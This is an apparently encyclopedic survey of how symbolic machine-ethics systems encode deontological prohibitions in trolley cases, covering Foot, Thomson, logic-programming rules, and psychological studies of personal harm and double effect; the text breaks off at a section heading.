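# Encoding refusals to harm, and the difference between personal and impersonal harm, in symbolic moral reasoning systems

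## Trolley cases, prohibitions and rules a machine can apply

Researchers in machine ethics, a field between computer science and moral philosophy, try to build machines that act ethically on their own. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 48 such machines that had been built or described in enough detail to build. Some learn from examples. Others apply a moral theory that their programmers wrote into them, and a small group of these deals with the trolley problem, a puzzle about killing.

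Most people accept diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Most also reject pushing a man in front of the trolley, although the result is the same. A program that only counts deaths would treat these acts the same. Since about 2007, researchers have tried to write rules that lead a machine to both verdicts. They need a way to make the program reject an act that would save lives, and a description of which acts it should reject. Philosophers had worked on both problems since the 1960s, and the researchers adopted their cases and most of their distinctions.

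### The cases

The British philosopher Philippa Foot started the discussion in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). She described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. She thought it obvious that he should steer towards the one. She then asked why a judge may not frame and execute an innocent man if that is the only way to stop a mob from killing five hostages, and why doctors may not kill somebody for "spare parts" that would save several patients.

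Foot based her answer on the distinction between negative duties not to injure people and positive duties to help them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help others, and Foot held that the duty not to injure is generally stricter than the duty to help.

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson gave the trolley problem its name and most of its standard cases. Thomson (1976), in *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem*, introduced a man who could stop the trolley by shoving a heavy bystander into its path. A set of course questions, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Thomson, ‘Killing, letting die, and the Trolley Problem’*, preserves her puzzle about him: the shove looks very like a surgeon's cutting up a healthy patient, but what is the likeness? Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*,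 then set out three cases in the form that later researchers used:

- **Switch.** The trolley's driver has fainted. A passer-by can throw a switch and turn the trolley away from five workmen onto a side track, where it will kill one.
- **Footbridge.** A heavy man is leaning over the railing of a bridge above the track. A shove would topple him into the trolley's path, which would kill him and save the five.
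- **Transplant.** Five patients need organs. A surgeon could save them all by cutting up a healthy young man who has come in for a check-up and who, when the surgeon asks, says no.

Everyone Thomson asked about Footbridge and the transplant case said the agent must not act, but she thought he was permitted to act in Switch.

Thomson seriously weakens Foot's answer by replacing the driver with a passer-by. A driver who does nothing kills five people with his trolley, whereas a passer-by who does nothing only lets them die. If killing one were always worse than letting five die, the passer-by would have to leave the switch alone.

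Thomson proposed instead that turning the trolley is permissible because it meets two conditions. The passer-by redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and the means he uses do not themselves infringe any of that one person's rights. The surgeon fails the first condition, since he does not move organ failure from his patients to the young man. Shoving the man off the footbridge does redirect the trolley's threat to him, but the shove infringes a right of his even if he lands unhurt. Thomson judged wobbling the handrail so that he falls to be as bad as a shove, since she counted the toppling as part of the agent's means. This matters because psychologists later based their notion of "personal" harm on harm that an agent inflicts directly on the victim.

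Thomson was reporting conversations, not survey results. By 2008 she had changed her mind about Switch and argued that a bystander would be wrong to turn the trolley, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. A programmer who copies the usual pattern of verdicts is therefore copying majority opinion, and philosophers still dispute whether that opinion is right.

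### What a prohibition adds to a count of deaths

A consequentialist theory judges acts by the states of affairs they bring about. On the simplest version, which counts only deaths, pushing the man in Footbridge is right because one person dies instead of five. A deontological constraint is a rule that forbids an act, such as killing an innocent person, even when the act would produce a better outcome. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, reserve the word "constraint" for restrictions that do not come from special relationships, such as a parent's to a child. A harm refusal is a person's or program's rejection of a harmful act that would bring about a greater good.

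Listing killings among the bad outcomes, even with a very large weight, does not have the same effect as prohibiting them. Suppose that two other people are each about to push somebody off a bridge, and that a machine can stop them both by pushing one man itself. If the machine only weighs outcomes, it pushes, because two killings are worse than one. Most familiar constraints forbid this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains, an agent may not do the forbidden thing even to reduce the number of times that others do it. Critics find this paradoxical, since a norm against killing then requires people to let more killings happen. Defenders reply that each agent has a duty not to kill, but nobody has a duty to minimise killings in general. Whichever side is right, a programmer who wants to encode such a constraint has to apply it to the machine's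 own options rather than to the total number of killings.

Constraints also differ in strength. An absolute constraint holds whatever is at stake; McNaughton and Rawling give the example of the traditional Catholic ban on intentionally killing the innocent. A threshold constraint stops applying once the alternative is bad enough, typically a catastrophe. Foot said expressly that she had not argued for an absolute constraint against injuring one person to help others.

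### Doing, allowing and intending

The constraint could be based on the old doctrine of doing and allowing, under which doing harm is, as Woollard puts it in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, "harder to justify than merely allowing harm". Philosophers disagree over how to distinguish the two. In the sense that concerned Foot, a person allows harm when he could stop a sequence of events already under way but does not. Warren Quinn based the distinction on action and inaction, while Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett proposed tests that compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The choice matters to a programmer because it is unsafe to assume that a machine that does nothing is merely allowing harm. In Foot's counterexample, an actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils it himself, even though his failure is an omission.

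The distinction between doing and allowing harm also conflicts with the common judgment that it is permissible to divert the trolley in Switch, as Thomson showed. Some philosophers defend the distinction by counting the redirection of an existing threat as allowing harm. This fits the common judgment, but critics see no moral difference between redirecting a trolley onto a man and causing his death in some other way.

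The other candidate looks at intention. Under the doctrine of double effect, harm may be permissible as a side effect of a sufficiently good end but not as an intended means to it. Harm is a means if the good result comes about through it. It is a side effect if the agent foresees it but it plays no part in reaching that result. In the version that Joseph Mangan gave in 1949, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets all four of these conditions:

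1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. The reason for accepting the bad effect is serious enough in proportion to it.

Switch meets all four conditions: turning the trolley is a neutral act, the passer-by intends only to save the five, the trolley misses them whether or not anyone stands on the side track, and five lives outweigh one. Footbridge fails the third condition because the man's body stops the trolley. Foot illustrated the difference with a tram driver and a judge. If the man on the other track finds a foothold and survives, the driver does not get down and kill him with a crowbar, whereas the judge needs his victim dead.

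Thomson turned this into something close to a computable test. The agent uses the one person as a means if the agent could not have saved the five had that person been absent just before the act. By this test, the agent uses the victim in Footbridge and the transplant case but not in Switch. She then argued that her own test was too simple. In the case now known as Loop, the side track bends back towards the five, and only a heavy man's body on it would stop the trolley from hitting them from behind. Without him the five would die, so the test classes him as a means. Yet Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made a major moral difference, and she thought the agent may still turn the trolley. Philosophers who ground constraints in a right against being used say the agent may not.

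Foot raised two further difficulties. In the first, potholers who dynamite a man stuck in the mouth of a cave could claim that they only meant to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect. Nobody would accept this, but it is hard to state how close to the agent's aim a harm must be to count as part of it. In the second, a hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but making it releases lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. His death is useful to no one, so it is plainly a side effect, and five lives are at stake against one, as in Switch. Foot still thought that making the gas was impermissible, and Thomson agreed.

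Psychological experiments by Joshua Knobe suggest that people's moral opinion of a result influences whether they call it intended. If so, a programmer who labels a death "a means" by hand may already be encoding the moral verdict that the system is supposed to derive.

### Facts, rules and exceptions

A deontic logic is a formal system for reasoning about whether acts are obligatory, forbidden or permitted. An act is obligatory if the agent must do it, forbidden if he must not, and permitted if it is not forbidden. Any one of these terms can be used to define the other two. For example, an act is forbidden exactly when not doing it is obligatory. People disagree about which term applies in Switch. Thomson found that some think the agent must turn the trolley, while others think only that he may.

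A symbolic system is a program that derives verdicts from explicit facts and rules by logical inference. Many of the systems that model trolley cases use logic programming. One common form is answer set programming, which turns a problem into a program whose "answer sets" are the possible solutions (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*). Here is a tiny program of this sort for Footbridge, in which `:-` means "if".

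```
shoves(push, man).
forbidden(A) :- shoves(A, X), not consents(X).

choose(push) :- not choose(wait).
choose(wait) :- not choose(push).

:- choose(A), forbidden(A).
```

The first line is a fact: the act of pushing shoves the man. The second is a rule that forbids an act if it shoves somebody who does not consent. The word `not` in it stands for default negation, so the rule applies whenever the program cannot derive that the man consents, even without proof that he objects. The next two lines make the program choose exactly one of the two acts, and taken alone they yield two answer sets, one with pushing and one with waiting. The last line, with nothing to the left of the sign, is an integrity constraint. It rejects any solution in which its condition holds, which eliminates pushing and leaves waiting.

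Adding the fact `consents(man).` stops the program from deriving that pushing is forbidden, so both solutions come back. In ordinary mathematical logic, a new premise never cancels an old conclusion, but with default negation it can. This is why Dyoub and colleagues think logic programming suits ethical rules, most of which have exceptions. If one adds `forbidden(wait).` instead, the constraint rejects both solutions and the program has no answer set.

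An integrity constraint is a feature of the programming language with no moral content of its own. In this program, it expresses a deontological constraint.

### Three ways to encode a refusal

The program removes the forbidden options, and a second step could then pick the remaining option with the fewest deaths. In Footbridge, waiting is the only option left, so the number of people on the track doesn't affect the choice.

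A programmer can also rank the options by lexical priority, which uses a lower rule only to break ties on the rules above it. Dictionaries order words this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Suppose the higher rule is "fewest forbidden acts" and the lower one is "fewest deaths". Pushing involves one forbidden act and one death, written (1, 1), while waiting involves no forbidden acts and five deaths, written (0, 5). Waiting ranks first because it involves fewer forbidden acts, and it would still rank first if it led to 1,000 deaths.

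The remaining method assigns a numerical penalty to the forbidden act. Suppose each death counts as 1 and pushing adds an extra penalty *w*. With five people on the track, the total penalty is *w* + 1 for pushing and 5 for waiting, so the system refuses to push only if *w* is above 4. With *n* people on the track, it refuses only if *w* > *n* − 1, so a large enough *n* overturns the refusal for any finite *w*. A finite penalty is therefore a threshold constraint in numerical form. If *w* is 10, the system refuses to push for up to ten people, is indifferent at eleven and pushes for twelve or more.

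In Foot's original case, the tram driver kills somebody whichever way he steers. A filter that forbids all killing therefore rules out both of his options, while a ranking can still compare them.

| Situation | Filter | Lexical priority | Penalty, *w* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge, 5 on the track | refuses | refuses | refuses (11 against 5) |
| Footbridge, 1,000 on the track | refuses | refuses | pushes (11 against 1,000) |
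| Tram driver, all killing forbidden | returns no option | steers towards the one | steers towards the one (11 against 15) |

Each of the driver's options involves one forbidden act, so they tie under the ranking, and the number of deaths breaks the tie. This matches Foot's verdict that the driver should do the least injury he can. The filter rules out both options and leaves him with none.

In 2006 Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello offered an early answer to this in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, a proposal to govern robots by logic. They argued that robots should perform only actions that can be proved permissible in a deontic logic chosen by humans. This is stricter than the program above, which allows anything it cannot show to be forbidden, because it also rules out acts that the ethical code does not address. In their demonstration, which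 Dyoub and colleagues summarise, one possible act was to end a patient's life support to secure organs for five others, which is nearly the transplant case. They wrote out several ethical codes, from harshly utilitarian to benevolent, and used a theorem prover to work out what each would have the machines do. If the proof failed, the robot was to suspend its operation and ask a human. That is sensible on a hospital ward when there is time, but in a trolley case it means that five people die. Tolmeijer and colleagues make the general point that a decision not to act also has a moral side.

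MedEthEx, an early adviser for medical dilemmas, gave each of several duties a weight and chose the action with the greatest weighted sum. Such a scheme always produces an answer, but somebody must justify the weights.

Lexical priority avoids the empty result and the arbitrary penalty, but it makes mistakes about which rules rank highest more serious. Thomson imagined a passer-by who needs a sharp tool to throw the switch, and the only one available is a nail file belonging to the man on the side track. People told her that the passer-by may clearly take it. If "never use another person's property without permission" were a higher-level rule, the machine would let five people die, or five thousand, rather than take the nail file. Uncertain harms cause a similar problem, because a tiny chance of breaking the higher rule could outweigh any number of certain deaths.

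All three methods also depend on how the programmer defines `forbidden`. If the rule covers every act that kills, the filter, the ranking and any penalty above 4 rule out acting in Switch as well as in Footbridge. If it covers only shoving without consent, as in the program above, the results in both cases match most people's judgments, but the rule doesn't forbid a machine from wobbling the handrail.

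## 2001–2009: How psychologists defined personal harm and then revised it

A programmer who wants a machine to reject the push in Footbridge but accept flipping the switch has to specify how the two actions differ. Philosophers had looked for a difference that would justify the two verdicts, while psychologists wanted to know what causes people to reach them. Between 2001 and 2009, psychologists proposed several competing accounts of "personal" harm. Programmers began to encode trolley cases while psychologists were still revising the definition.

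### The 2001 criteria

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Joshua Greene and his colleagues at Princeton doubted that any readily accessible set of principles captures people's usual verdicts on trolley cases. They argued that people don't simply object to using somebody as a means, because most people accept turning the trolley in the Loop case, where one person's body stops it. They proposed instead that the thought of pushing a man to his death upsets people more than the thought of hitting a switch, and that this emotional reaction leads them to reject the push.

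They tested the idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates read 60 dilemmas in a scanner and judged each proposed act "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some of the dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or by train. fMRI data are too noisy for a comparison of Switch and Footbridge alone, so the researchers needed a set of dilemmas resembling each, and they had to decide which features made a dilemma similar to one or the other. Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, later wrote that they did not know which features were relevant and "hazarded a guess".

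Two coders classed a moral dilemma as personal if the act met all of these criteria:

1. One could reasonably expect it to lead to serious bodily harm.
2. The harm would befall a particular person, or members of a particular group.
3. The harm would not result from deflecting an existing threat onto somebody else.

The ban on deflected threats parallels Thomson's distinction. Somebody who deflects a trolley has, as the researchers put it, "edited" a harm without having "authored" it, and they expected this to provoke less emotion. In the notation of the Footbridge program above, the definition becomes a single rule:

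```
personal(A) :- bodily_harm(A, V), particular(V),
               not deflects_threat(A, V).
```

The researchers called such violations "up close and personal", but their rule requires neither touch nor nearness. Drop Man counts as personal because the trap door seriously harms a particular man and nobody deflects the trolley. Foot's hospital gas case also counts as personal, although the doctors never go near the patient who breathes the fumes.

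`deflects_threat` also needs a narrower meaning than Thomson's sense of redirecting a threat. She counted the shove in Footbridge as a redirection, so a program using her sense would class the case as impersonal. To match the coders' result, the predicate has to cover moving the threat to the victim but exclude moving the victim to the threat.

Brain scans showed more activity during personal dilemmas than during impersonal or non-moral ones in the medial frontal gyrus, the posterior cingulate gyrus and the angular gyrus, which earlier studies had linked with emotion. Areas linked with working memory were less active. The second experiment gave nearly the same results, but activity in the right middle frontal gyrus, one of the working-memory areas, no longer differed between the types of dilemma.

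These scans are weak evidence for the three criteria. The personal set included Footbridge, stealing one person's organs for five others, and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat. Any moral dilemma that failed a criterion went into the impersonal set, so that set included a version of Switch, keeping the money from a lost wallet, and voting for a policy that would cause deaths. Stealing organs differs from keeping lost money in far more than three ways, so a difference between the scans for the two sets could have many causes. The researchers called the distinction a "first cut".

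### Reaction times and the dual-process theory

The second experiment also measured how long people took to answer. Greene and his colleagues expected something like the Stroop effect, in which people are slow to name the green ink of the word "red" because they cannot help reading it. They expected people who approved of the push to take longer because they would have to answer against their own emotional reaction. For personal dilemmas, "appropriate" answers did take significantly longer than "inappropriate" ones. The researchers found no significant difference for impersonal and non-moral dilemmas.

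Greene and various colleagues developed a dual-process theory of moral judgment from this work. In this theory, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as disapproval of killing one person to save several, while slower, controlled reasoning drives characteristically utilitarian judgments, such as approval of the same killing. In *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene, Nystrom and colleagues described the two kinds of process as sometimes competing. They found that utilitarian answers to difficult personal dilemmas were associated with more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in cognitive control.

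McGuire, Langdon and colleagues (2009) reexamined the 2001 data dilemma by dilemma in *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* and found that a few items had produced the whole reaction-time effect. In these items, somebody commits a personal harm with no compelling benefit to justify it, and nearly everybody quickly rejects the action.

Pooling reaction times from easy and hard dilemmas can mislead. Suppose people take six seconds on average to give either answer in the hard dilemmas, but say "inappropriate" after three seconds in the easy ones. The pooled average is then shorter for "inappropriate", even though approving took no longer than disapproving in the hard dilemmas. When McGuire and colleagues looked only at dilemmas with a real conflict, such as Footbridge, the difference in reaction times disappeared.

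Greene conceded the point in his reply and called the reanalysis "an excellent piece of scientific detective-work". He kept the dual-process theory because by then he had other evidence for it. In a 2008 experiment, he and his colleagues had given people a second mental task while they judged difficult dilemmas. The extra load slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones. Other researchers had found that patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in emotion, gave about five times as many utilitarian answers as healthy people.

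Greene also complained that his critics had conflated two separate claims. The dual-process theory concerns how people reach a verdict, while the personal/impersonal distinction concerns which features of a case trigger the emotional process. Either claim could be right even if the other were wrong. He wrote that a single system could in principle produce the verdicts by weighing the three criteria against a utilitarian principle. This is the most useful part of the exchange for a programmer, because a machine can apply a predicate for personal harm without any model of emotion, and evidence that emotion drives the human verdict does not settle what the predicate should contain.

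### Action, means and contact

The 2001 sets varied too many things at once to identify the relevant features. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, instead wrote pairs of cases that differed in one feature only. They tested three principles, with six pairs for each:

- **Action.** Harm through an act is worse than the same harm through an omission.
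- **Intention.** Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect.
- **Contact.** Harm through physical contact with the victim is worse than harm without it.

On a website, 332 people rated every case from 1 ("forbidden") through 4 ("permissible") to 7 ("obligatory"). Drop Man appeared in a pair for each principle, with a boxcar in place of the trolley. Participants rated Footbridge 1.07 points lower than Drop Man, which is the effect of contact. They rated Drop Man 0.50 points lower than a case in which a lever diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops a man in front of it, and 0.70 points lower than a case in which the man is about to fall anyway and the agent declines to stop him.

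Seventeen of the 18 pairs differed significantly in the predicted direction, and the last, a contact pair, differed in that direction but not significantly. The effect of acting ranged from 0.26 to 1.69 points, that of means from 0.24 to 1.12, and that of contact from 0.10 to 1.07. So all three features matter to people, but how much each one matters depends on the story. A rule that forbids every harm by contact and permits every other harm would treat an often small difference in opinion as absolute.

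When a participant's ratings had followed one of the principles, Cushman and colleagues then showed them the two cases side by side and asked them to explain their ratings. The researchers counted an explanation as sufficient if it named a factual difference between the cases that could account for the ratings.

| Principle | Sufficient explanations | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
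|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intention | 32% | 22% | 17% |

Fewer than a third of the explanations for the intention pairs were sufficient, even though a quarter of the participants had studied some moral philosophy. In 29% of these explanations, people assumed facts that were not in the story or said they had given the wrong answer by mistake, for instance by clicking the wrong button.

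Programmers often build symbolic systems by asking people for their rules and writing the rules down. These results suggest that people would say a lot about the difference between acting and omitting but little about the difference between means and side effects, although both affect their verdicts. The programmer has to infer the second distinction from people's judgments or take it from philosophers. People could often name physical contact as a factor but were reluctant to call it morally valid, so a system that relied on contact would reproduce their verdicts for a reason that many of them would not endorse.

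### Acting on the threat or on the victim

In *Throwing a Bomb on a Person Versus Throwing a Person on a Bomb*, Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich (2007) focused on what the intervention acts on. In their scenario, a bomb is about to explode in a restaurant. In one version, someone can throw the bomb at one guest to save the others. In the other version, he can throw one guest onto the bomb, so that the body smothers the explosion. One guest dies either way, but people find it more acceptable to throw the bomb.

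Waldmann and Dieterich called the thing that does the damage, such as the bomb or the trolley, the "agent" of the harm and the victim its "patient". Elsewhere in the literature, the agent is the person who decides. Throwing the bomb is an intervention on the agent of harm, and throwing the guest is an intervention on the patient.

They explained the difference by where people direct their attention. If the intervention moves the bomb, people think about the places where it could go off and compare the number of victims in each. If it moves the guest, people focus on him and compare his death with what would have happened if no one had moved him. He would have lived, so the act looks terrible, and people pay less attention to the guests it saves.

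This account predicts that people will accept both Switch and Loop, because the passer-by acts on the trolley in each, even though the man in Loop is used as a means. Consistent with this, Waldmann and Dieterich found that people judged Loop no more harshly than a version in which the death is only a side effect. In Drop Man, however, the trap door moves the victim, so the account groups the case with Footbridge.

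The restaurant pair cannot prove the point alone, because the two cases differ in more than the place of intervention. Throwing a guest on the bomb involves laying hands on him and using his body as a shield, while throwing the bomb at him involves neither. Someone who thinks physical contact matters, or who accepts the doctrine of double effect, would therefore expect the same verdicts. The pair still became important for machine ethics because the builders of MoralDM, one of the first programs to model such judgments, used cases from this paper.

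### Personal force

Greene's own replacement for the 2001 criteria was personal force, which Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) defined in *Pushing Moral Buttons* as force from the agent's own muscles that acts directly on the victim. Pushing a man with one's hands or a pole involves personal force. Shooting him does not, because the force comes from an explosion, and neither does opening a trap door under him, because gravity makes him fall.

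The pole separates force from contact, which Cushman and colleagues had not done. In the new experiment, each participant read one of four versions of the footbridge story and rated the act on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability. Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, reprinted the study with these mean ratings:

| How the man gets onto the track | Near him | Contact | Personal force | Mean rating |
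|---|---|---|---|---|
| A push by hand (Footbridge) | yes | yes | yes | 3.89 |
| A push with a pole | yes | no | yes | 4.15 |
| A trap door, with the switch beside him | yes | no | no | 5.14 |
| A trap door, with a remote switch (Drop Man) | no | no | no | 5.02 |

The pole made no significant difference compared with the hands, and neither did distance from the switch. Replacing the pole with a trap door raised the rating by a point. The researchers got the same pattern from 91 people with a story about an overloaded speedboat, whose driver must get rid of a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers. On the seven-point scale, pushing the passenger overboard by hand scored 2.28, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he tumbled off the back 3.3. They concluded that the contact effect of 2006 was really an effect of personal force. (A replication by Lynds and Mackinnon in 2024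 again found lower ratings for personal force, though FORRT's *Pushing moral buttons*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the overall outcome as mixed.)

The man's death is a means in all four footbridge versions, so they cannot show whether personal force matters when the death is a side effect. A further experiment varied both features. In Loop, the death is a means, but the agent uses no personal force. Another version of Loop, also without personal force, adds a heavy weight behind the man, so the weight stops the trolley and his death is only a side effect. The other two stories are set on a narrow footbridge, where a man stands between the agent, Joe, and the switch that would divert the trolley. In one, Joe runs for the switch and knocks the man off as he passes. In the other, he has to push the man out of the way to reach it.

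The researchers also recoded 19 of the 2006 dilemmas by the same two features and reanalysed the old ratings.

| Condition | New dilemmas (nine-point scale) | 2006 dilemmas (seven-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Means, personal force | 4.98 | 2.92 |
| Side effect, personal force | 6.25 | 4.53 |
| Means, no personal force | 5.9 | 3.58 |
| Side effect, no personal force | 5.9 | 4.25 |

In the new dilemmas, making the harm a means lowered the rating by 1.27 points if Joe used personal force and had almost no effect otherwise. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of one feature depends on the other. Knocking a man off a bridge by running into him involves contact, personal force, a new threat and a change to the victim's path, yet people accepted it about as readily as Loop. This is evidence against any rule that relies on only one of those features. Greene and colleagues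 acknowledged that this objection might not apply to Waldmann and Dieterich if they meant only intended interventions on the victim.

A programmer could read the result as a rule with two conditions:

```
personal(A) :- harms(A, V), personal_force(A, V), means(A, V).
```

The 2006 dilemmas show that this is too simple. Making the harm a means lowered ratings by 1.61 points with personal force and by 0.67 points without it, and both effects were significant. Greene accepted in 2016 that using harm as a means has a weak effect of its own. He added that the theory does not explain why people rate Drop Man lower than Loop, since both use harm as a means and neither involves personal force. The original team had speculated that dropping someone onto a track is a further intentional harm, separate from the collision.

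The coding of `means` is also open to dispute. The researchers counted pushing the man out of Joe's way as intentional harm because Joe has to push him to reach the switch. By Thomson's test the man is not a means, because Joe would have reached the switch more easily without him. The push is necessary, as the researchers conceded, but the harm strictly is not. Foot's potholers raise the same problem. A system that used Thomson's test would classify the harm in Joe's case as a side effect and could not then explain the case's low rating.

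Some participants may have doubted that a man's body could stop a trolley, even if the story said it would, so the researchers asked how likely the plan was to work in real life. Participants who expected a worse outcome gave lower ratings, and the researchers adjusted the mean ratings for this. A symbolic system takes the stated facts as certain, so its verdict may differ from people's because they were judging a riskier act.

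Greene does not think personal force deserves its influence on moral judgment. He remarks that if a friend telephoned from the tracks for advice, nobody would answer that it depends on whether the friend would have to push. Somebody who wants to predict human verdicts still has good reason to encode personal force, but encoding it in a machine meant to act well would first require an argument that using one's own muscles makes a moral difference.

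### The choice of a predicate

The definitions disagree most clearly about Drop Man. It belongs with Switch if personal harm is defined by contact or personal force, but with Footbridge if it is defined by the victim's use as a means, the place of intervention or the 2001 criteria. The 2009 participants rated it between the two, a little over a point above Footbridge and a little under a point below Loop. A yes-or-no predicate cannot represent an intermediate rating, so the programmer has to classify the case as personal or impersonal, or let several features contribute to the verdict.

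The four standard cases are also too few to test the choice. Contact and personal force have the same values in all four, and differ only in further cases such as the push with a pole. The place of intervention and the novelty of the threat also coincide in all four, but they differ in Foot's hospital gas case, where the doctors create a new threat without doing anything to the victim directly. A program could therefore give the right verdict on all four cases and still contain the wrong rule. In the table, "means" follows Thomson's test, and "new" follows the 2001 coders, who did not count bringing the man to the trolley as deflecting it.

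| Feature | Switch | Footbridge | Loop | Drop Man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical contact with the victim | no | yes | no | no |
| Personal force on the victim | no | yes | no | no |
| Harm as a means | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Place of intervention | trolley | victim | trolley | victim |
| New or redirected threat | redirected | new | redirected | new |

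## 2007–2016: Deriving intended harm from the structure of an act

The psychologists who ran these experiments read each story and decided for themselves whether the victim's death was a means. John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, tried to state the steps ordinary people follow to work this out. The computer scientists Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya then used his cases and findings to build programs that apply the doctrine of double effect.

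### From a story to a tree of acts

Mikhail borrowed his approach from linguistics. Noam Chomsky had argued that people can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones because they know rules that most of them could not state. In *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998) suggested that people tell permissible acts from impermissible ones in much the same way. They proposed that a judgment depends on how the listener mentally represents the act, and that the wording of a story affects the judgment only by changing that representation. They described the representation as an "act tree", adapting the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of how one act generates another. For example, someone flips a switch, which lights a room and thereby wakes a sleeper.

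Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, developed this into a computational model. Listeners convert a trolley story into a tree before they apply any moral rule to it. The conversion has five steps:

1. They pick out the acts in the story and put them in order of time.
2. They break the acts down into causes and effects. "He kills the man" becomes "he does something that causes the man's death".
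3. They mark effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. They infer the agent's purpose. Unless the story suggests otherwise, they assume that he is aiming at the good effects and not at the bad ones.
5. They look for acts of a kind that the law recognises, above all battery, and find their place in the tree.

In law, a person commits battery by causing harmful contact with somebody who has not consented to it. Offensive contact also counts, but it isn't relevant to the trolley cases. The person need not touch the victim directly, so a man who makes a trolley hit somebody commits battery even from far away. Trolley stories don't mention battery and seldom mention consent, so listeners have to infer both.

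Here are simplified trees for Switch and Footbridge. An arrow means "and thereby", and capitals mark the agent's purpose.

```
Switch
  throw the switch -> turn the trolley -> SAVE THE FIVE
                            |
                            +-> trolley hits the man (battery) -> he dies

Footbridge
  shove the man (battery) -> trolley hits him (battery) -> SAVE THE FIVE
                                     |
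                                     +-> he dies
```

The upper line of each tree shows the purpose and the means to it, and the lower line shows the side effects. In Switch, the battery is on the lower line, because the diverted trolley would miss the five even if nobody were on the side track. In Footbridge, the agent commits two batteries as means to his purpose, one by shoving the man and one by making the trolley hit him.

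Mikhail argued that people tacitly know two legal rules, which they apply to the finished tree. One prohibits intentional battery. The other is the doctrine of double effect, under which an otherwise prohibited act may be permissible if the battery is only a side effect, the good effects outweigh the bad ones and the agent has no better alternative. The passer-by in Switch meets these conditions, but the man on the footbridge does not, because he commits battery on purpose, as a step towards saving the five.

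In both trees the death is a side effect. The man's body has to stop the trolley in Footbridge, but he doesn't have to die. A rule against intentional killing would therefore have the problem Foot raised with her potholers. Prohibiting purposeful battery avoids that problem, because blowing a man to pieces is harmful contact whether or not anyone intends his death.

The battery rule also fits the two stories about Joe on the narrow footbridge better than Thomson's test does. It forbids Joe to push the man out of his way, because the push is a step in Joe's plan, but allows him to knock the man off while running past, because that contact is a side effect. Participants' ratings of the two stories differed in the same direction. Foot's hospital gas case remains a problem for the rule, which permits making the gas.

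### How well the model fits people's judgments

Mikhail and colleagues first tested their trees in three experiments with 125 people aged 18 to 60. Men and women largely agreed about which acts were permissible, and their judgments matched what the trees predicted. Participants explained their judgments with widely varying principles and were consistently unable to state the rules that the researchers thought they were following.

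A much larger study followed in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which Mikhail co-wrote. It analysed answers from about 5,000 visitors to a Harvard website. They came from 120 countries, but most were from English-speaking ones. Each person judged three dilemmas and a control story in which the agent could avoid any death without a trade-off. The researchers compared only each person's first answer, so that one case could not influence another.

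| Case | Contact with the man | People who judged the act permissible |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, with a passenger who turns the train | side effect | 89% |
| Footbridge | means | 11% |
| Man-in-front | side effect | 72% |
| Loop | means | 56% |

Man-in-front is the version of Loop in which a heavy object behind the man, rather than his body, slows the trolley. Comparing these two cases therefore isolates the difference between means and side effect, whereas Switch and Footbridge also differ in physical contact and in whether the agent creates a new threat. The comparison of Switch with Footbridge included 2,646 people, and the comparison of Loop with Man-in-front included 2,612.

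Both differences were statistically significant, but approval fell by 78 percentage points between Switch and Footbridge and by only 16 between Man-in-front and Loop. The distinction between means and side effect evidently influences people, but on these figures it does not explain most of their aversion to the push. Approval also differed by 17 points between Switch and Man-in-front, which the model treats alike. Some participants may have missed the significance of the heavy object, although the website showed a diagram with both looping stories.

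The differences ran in the same direction across age, sex, education, religion and nationality, as far as the sample allowed Hauser and colleagues to check. Most participants again did not give a justification that could account for their answers. The researchers took this as a sign that people apply the doctrine of double effect without being aware of it. The looping pair supports a weaker claim, that the doctrine is one influence among several, since more than half of the participants accepted an act the doctrine forbids.

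### The dispute over the comparison with language

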